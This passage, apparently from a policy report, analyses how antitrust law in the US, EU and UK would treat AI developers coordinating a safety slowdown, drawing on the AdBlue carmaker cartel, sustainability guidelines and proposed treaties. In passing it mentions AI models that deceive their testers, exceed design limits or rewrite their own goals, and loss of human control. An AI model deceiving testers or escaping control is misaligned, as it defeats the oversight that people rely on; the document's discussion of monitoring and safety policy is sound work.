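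Thresholds address the complaint about compliance costs fairly well, but they do not settle who writes the standards. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued after the November essay that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who could block a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The confidential draft lends some support to his first objection, because Anthropic was proposing the legal test for blocking its own models and its rivals'. Congress could reduce that influence by publishing the drafts it receives and letting developers appeal in court when an agency blocks their models.

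The waiting period fits the capture theory less well. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, it restrains the leader while companies just behind keep working. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its position would more likely ask for expensive audits than for a rule that delays it by two or three months. But a new company that reached the frontier would face the same wait, and would also have to pay for safeguards that its older rivals had already paid for.

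### What the next Congress plans

The incoming Democratic majorities have not settled how to write an AI law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

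The most advanced plan is probably the new version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is writing. It would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues describe it as making companies reveal more about how AI helps build AI. Amodei would also make them wait. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes by the start of December, and she may go ahead without him.

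Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. If Congress required a 60-day wait and California later required 90, a developer would follow California's rule there, and perhaps everywhere. Stronger state laws would stay in force even if the federal law were weak, but developers might have to follow several sets of rules. That would raise the fixed costs that Sacks and other critics complain about and make the exemption for small companies more important.

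More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. George Whitesides, one of its leaders, also sponsored the House bill to let AI companies coordinate without antitrust liability, so some members may see binding rules and an antitrust exemption as complementary. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

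President Trump is the main obstacle to binding rules. He argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass most bills. To override a veto, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. Voters may put some pressure on Republicans, since more than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

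Amodei answers the objection about China by proposing to restrict its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and American data centres, so that developers in the United States can move more carefully. This part of his plan has more Republican support than the rest. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican Speaker, and Jeffries both want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, which Congress could pass before the new members take office.

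## Competition law outside the United States

Congress can decide how American enforcers and courts treat a slowdown, but not how other countries treat it. The leading developers sell their models in many countries, and each can apply its own competition law to an agreement that affects its market. For example, if developers in San Francisco agree to delay a model, subscribers in Paris also have to wait for it.

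### Why American permission would not be enough

The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in a 1988 case about wood pulp. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had fined producers from outside the European Community for coordinating their prices to customers inside it. The Court held that European law applied regardless of where the producers had made their agreement, because they had carried it out by selling in Europe. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law. The Court rejected this as an objection because the statute allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings because other features of the market could explain the similar prices, but it did not change the rule on jurisdiction.

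The exemption in Schiff's bill would likewise allow companies to coordinate but not require them to. A developer could notify the Justice Department, delay its model legally under American law, and still be investigated by the European Commission. If Congress instead required every developer to delay, the Commission would have no agreement to investigate.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Customers can also sue for damages in national courts. Under its guidelines on fines, the Commission may reduce a penalty if public authorities encouraged the conduct, but their encouragement does not make the agreement legal. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a nearly identical ban on anticompetitive agreements, with the same maximum fine.

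### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from making agreements that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on training runs would limit technical development, and a cap on computing power might limit investment as well.

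If an agreement restricts competition "by object", it is harmful enough by nature that the European Commission does not have to prove any effect. This resembles the American per se rule, but companies can still try to justify such an agreement under a written exception in European law.

Article 101 also covers contacts between rivals that fall short of an agreement. In T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), five mobile phone operators had met once and discussed cutting their payments to dealers. The Court of Justice held that one meeting could be enough to break the law, and that companies that stay in the market are presumed to use what they learn from rivals. If developer A mentions at a safety meeting that its next model will be delayed until June, developers B and C may have to prove that they ignored the date.

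A good motive does not take an agreement outside the ban in Article 101(1) of the EU treaty. In Wouters (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar prohibit partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Commission will not apply that reasoning generally to agreements with environmental or social aims. In the European Superleague case (2023), the Court held that the reasoning also cannot save an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Developers who agreed to slow down would therefore have to rely on the exception in Article 101(3).

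### The exception applied to a slowdown

The third paragraph of Article 101 permits an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Its restrictions are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

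The companies have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. The EU ended formal advance approval in 2004, so the companies must judge the agreement themselves, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

In the earlier example, three developers agree to hold back their next models for 90 days because early versions can attack power grids. They could argue that a safer model is technical progress even if it arrives later. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, they would have to show how the benefit will come about and estimate its size. They could describe their planned repairs and warnings to grid operators, but they would find it much harder to estimate the damage that the delay prevents.

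The requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits is probably the hardest to meet, because most of the people the delay protects may not use the developers' services. The guidelines count benefits to a wider group, but only if the customers largely belong to that group and their share outweighs their loss. Suppose the delay reduces the chance of an attack costing Europeans €100 billion from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected benefit is €500 million. If customers make up a fifth of the people at risk, their share is €100 million. If they lose €300 million because better models arrive late, the agreement fails the requirement, even though Europeans as a whole gain €200 million. It could meet the requirement only if customers made up more than 60 per cent of the people at risk.

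The developers could count other benefits to their customers. Customers may get a more reliable model, or may willingly pay more for one that is less dangerous to other people. Surveys could provide some evidence of this, but customers know little about the risks of a model that no one has released.

The developers have a better argument that the restriction is indispensable. Little and colleagues note that the guidelines accept that a company may lose out by acting first, or that rivals may profit from its efforts without contributing. This is close to the developers' account of the AI race. But the Commission could ask why they needed to delay every model rather than only those that failed a test, and why the EU's existing AI law was not enough.

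The time limit would help to show that competition would continue. The guidelines do not disqualify an agreement for a temporary loss of competition, and they allow an industry-wide agreement on one aspect of a product if companies still compete on others. Developers could still compete on price and their existing models during the 90 days. An indefinite ceiling on capability would be much harder to defend.

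An agreement to briefly delay models that failed a common test might therefore qualify if the evidence of danger was strong. An agreement that does not qualify is void under Article 101's second paragraph, so a developer could not collect a penalty in court from a rival that broke it.

### The German carmakers' technical meetings

In July 2021, the European Commission punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development for the first time. The case concerned diesel cars that inject a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills, but takes up space and adds cost.

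BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular meetings called "circles of five". Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains that they were developing it to meet EU emissions standards, which was a legitimate reason to cooperate. But between June 2009 and October 2014 they also agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They reached a common view of how much AdBlue an average car would use, and exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points.

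Each company then knew that its rivals were unlikely to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission found that this restricted competition by object, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). The Commission did not find that the cars broke emissions standards, so a company can obey every safety rule and still violate competition law by agreeing with rivals not to exceed them.

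BMW Group said that it had built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission had recognised this, but it still had to pay about €373 million. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that a restriction by object is illegal even if nobody carries it out. A developer that joined a slowdown and secretly kept training would therefore still be liable for the agreement.

Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million, after a 45 per cent reduction for helping with the investigation. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This leniency policy creates another prisoner's dilemma, because each member of a secret agreement can escape a large fine by being the first to report the others. All three companies settled, so no court reviewed the Commission's reasoning.

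The carmakers' talks also included much lawful work. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the companies, lists eight joint activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The table compares five of them with possible work on AI safety.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | Comparable work on AI safety |
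|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own cars | Shared testing software that each developer runs on its own models |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more | Minimum requirements for monitoring AI agents |
| Standardised the tank's filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent effect on cleaning | A common format for incident reports |
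| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | They shared data on demand only in anonymous, combined form | Industry totals of attacks, without company names |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They limited it to influencing legislation | A joint proposal to lawmakers |

Developers can safely discuss how to detect a model that deceives its testers, and could write software together to do it. But if they also agreed that none would use more than 5 per cent of its computing power on monitoring, because more would make products slower, they would be limiting how well each protects its customers, much as the carmakers did with the tanks. The 1969 case against American carmakers involved a similar accusation.

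Developers taking part in a slowdown would be holding back the technology that poses the danger, not a safety device, which could strengthen their case under the exception. But the slowdown would still fall under the ban, because Article 101 covers technical development of any kind. Ashurst reports that when the Commission announced the fines, its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, warned companies not to "limit the full potential of any type of technology".

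### How much safety cooperation European law permits

*AI & Antitrust*, a 2021 article by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines the conflict between AI safety and competition law, focusing on the EU. It reviews forms of cooperation that safety researchers had proposed and argues that careful design could reduce much of the legal risk. Felstead later reached a similar view of testing and incident reports under American law, but showed that careful design does little to reduce the legal risk of a binding pause. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between rivals have since made EU law clearer.

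Those guidelines include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which can have social aims, including human rights, as well as environmental ones. AI safety could plausibly count, though the Commission did not write the chapter with it in mind. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* gives the example of a shared database about suppliers' practices that does not oblige companies to buy from anyone. A shared database of attacks on AI models would be similar if it left each developer to choose its own response.

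The guidelines offer a "soft safe harbour" for common sustainability standards. To qualify, companies must develop the standard openly, let any competitor take part, and leave one another free to decide whether to adopt or exceed it. They may exchange sensitive information only as far as the standard requires, and must give outsiders fair access to the result. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is no more than 20 per cent.

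The largest AI developers would probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that their standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Little and colleagues criticise the Commission for not defining "significant". The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start without Meta might also not be open enough. A common testing method could meet all these conditions if the companies opened the process, but an agreed release date could not, because each company must remain free to decide what it does beyond the standard.

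Separate EU rules exempt some joint research and development, as EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* explains. Competitors qualify for that exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. A large joint safety laboratory might therefore need its own legal analysis even if it imposed no restrictions outside the project.

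Guidance can also make companies more cautious. According to a competition lawyer's column in PYMNTS (2023), some companies say the 2023 guidelines discourage them from cooperating with rivals on sustainability at all. Their complaint concerns environmental projects, but an AI developer would also have to produce evidence without knowing how much would be enough.

### The UK's environmental guidance as a model

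The UK's CMA went further in its Green Agreements Guidance, also from 2023. For agreements that fight climate change, it counts the benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the product. If the power grid example were set in the UK, the CMA would compare the whole £500 million benefit with the £300 million loss, and the agreement would meet the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

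The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans with it. It does not expect to fine companies that disclose the relevant facts and resolve any concerns it raises, though private plaintiffs could still sue them. In 2023, for example, it reviewed a Fairtrade Foundation plan for supermarkets to commit to buying more Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa, and did not expect to take action.

Both ideas could help with AI safety. The case for counting benefits to everyone is at least as strong when an AI disaster would mainly harm people who never bought the model. The UK's AI Security Institute could advise the CMA on whether a test or delay would reduce a particular danger.

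But the CMA justified its special treatment of climate change partly by the UK's binding climate commitments. Experts can also measure a tonne of carbon dioxide and estimate the damage it does. AI risk has no similar legal target, and there is no accepted way to measure how much a 90-day delay reduces it. The CMA's advice procedure would therefore be easier to copy than its wider count of benefits, and the procedure would work best for testing and incident reports. For a slowdown, Parliament would first need to say how much danger justifies a loss of competition.

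### How companies and officials wrote the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented. The drafting took almost ten months and finished about two months late.

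Each company decides for itself whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the AI Act but has to show compliance in another way. Signatories to the safety chapter set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. As with the Seoul commitments, rivals can continue when one developer's model fails its criteria, so the code does not create a coordinated slowdown.

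The process kept the companies from negotiating their duties alone and gave critics drafts to read, but the companies still had influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had received their own workshops with the experts. Even so, a rule that favours incumbents is easier to notice when independent authors write it and the drafts are public than it would be in the private talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

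The code is not exempt from Article 101. If the signatories privately agreed on a common threshold for holding models back, they could not defend that agreement by arguing that each had signed the code separately.

### Burnham's proposed compact and China's reply

The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to reach an international agreement on such safeguards. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker that could use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to secure a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposal the "Manchester Compact".

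*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four safeguards: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves useful purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these sets a slower pace for AI development. Disclosure and independent checks carry little antitrust risk. The promise of human control could require a delay if a developer could not control its newest model, but Burnham has not said who would order the delay.

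Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027 but acknowledged that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the meantime, he has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to companies and other governments. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Trump has dismissed the need for international safeguards, and most of the leading developers are American.

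China's government objected to Amodei's September essay mainly because he wanted to keep restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Amodei's plan does not fully resolve this problem, because he asks China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while trying to keep it behind.

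Senior Chinese advisers and academics rejected a slowdown again at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development rather than powerful people with vested interests. Neither man was announcing government policy.

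Their position leaves some room for agreement. Gao's exceptions resemble the loss of control that Amodei fears. Gong supports mandatory incident reporting and wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident, so that they can use the incident notification system they announced in September. By December the system's status was unclear, and the two governments' lead officials did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen.

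### Whether a treaty would avoid the problem

A treaty could remove most of the antitrust risk if each government required its developers to obey the agreed limit. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised horizontal guidelines* notes that agreements made only to ensure compliance with binding international treaties are unlikely to violate Article 101.

According to Little and colleagues, the legal requirements must be precise enough. A treaty that capped the computing power used in a training run could meet that test. One that required developers only to keep AI under human control would not, because they would have to settle the details themselves. Burnham's four principles are similarly broad, so a compact that only repeated them would offer little protection, even if governments made it binding.

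In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to reduce production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US government gave existing producers allowances based on their past output, so they could cut production without forming a cartel. Because scarcity could give those producers a windfall, Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover it. A treaty that slowed AI could likewise enrich the developers that already had the best models, even if none of them had colluded.

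The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Governments could similarly offer access to advanced chips in return for joining an AI treaty. That would conflict with Amodei's plan to withhold chips from China whether or not it joins, which would leave China with much less to gain from accepting the limits. Inspectors would find it harder to detect hidden training runs than to count the output of chemical plants.

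The United States, the EU and the UK could conclude a treaty without China. This would solve much of the competition law problem for their developers, but Chinese developers could keep racing. A treaty on incident reporting has a better chance of including China, since Chinese advisers already support mandatory reporting. But companies need the least legal protection for that kind of cooperation, and it would not by itself slow AI development.
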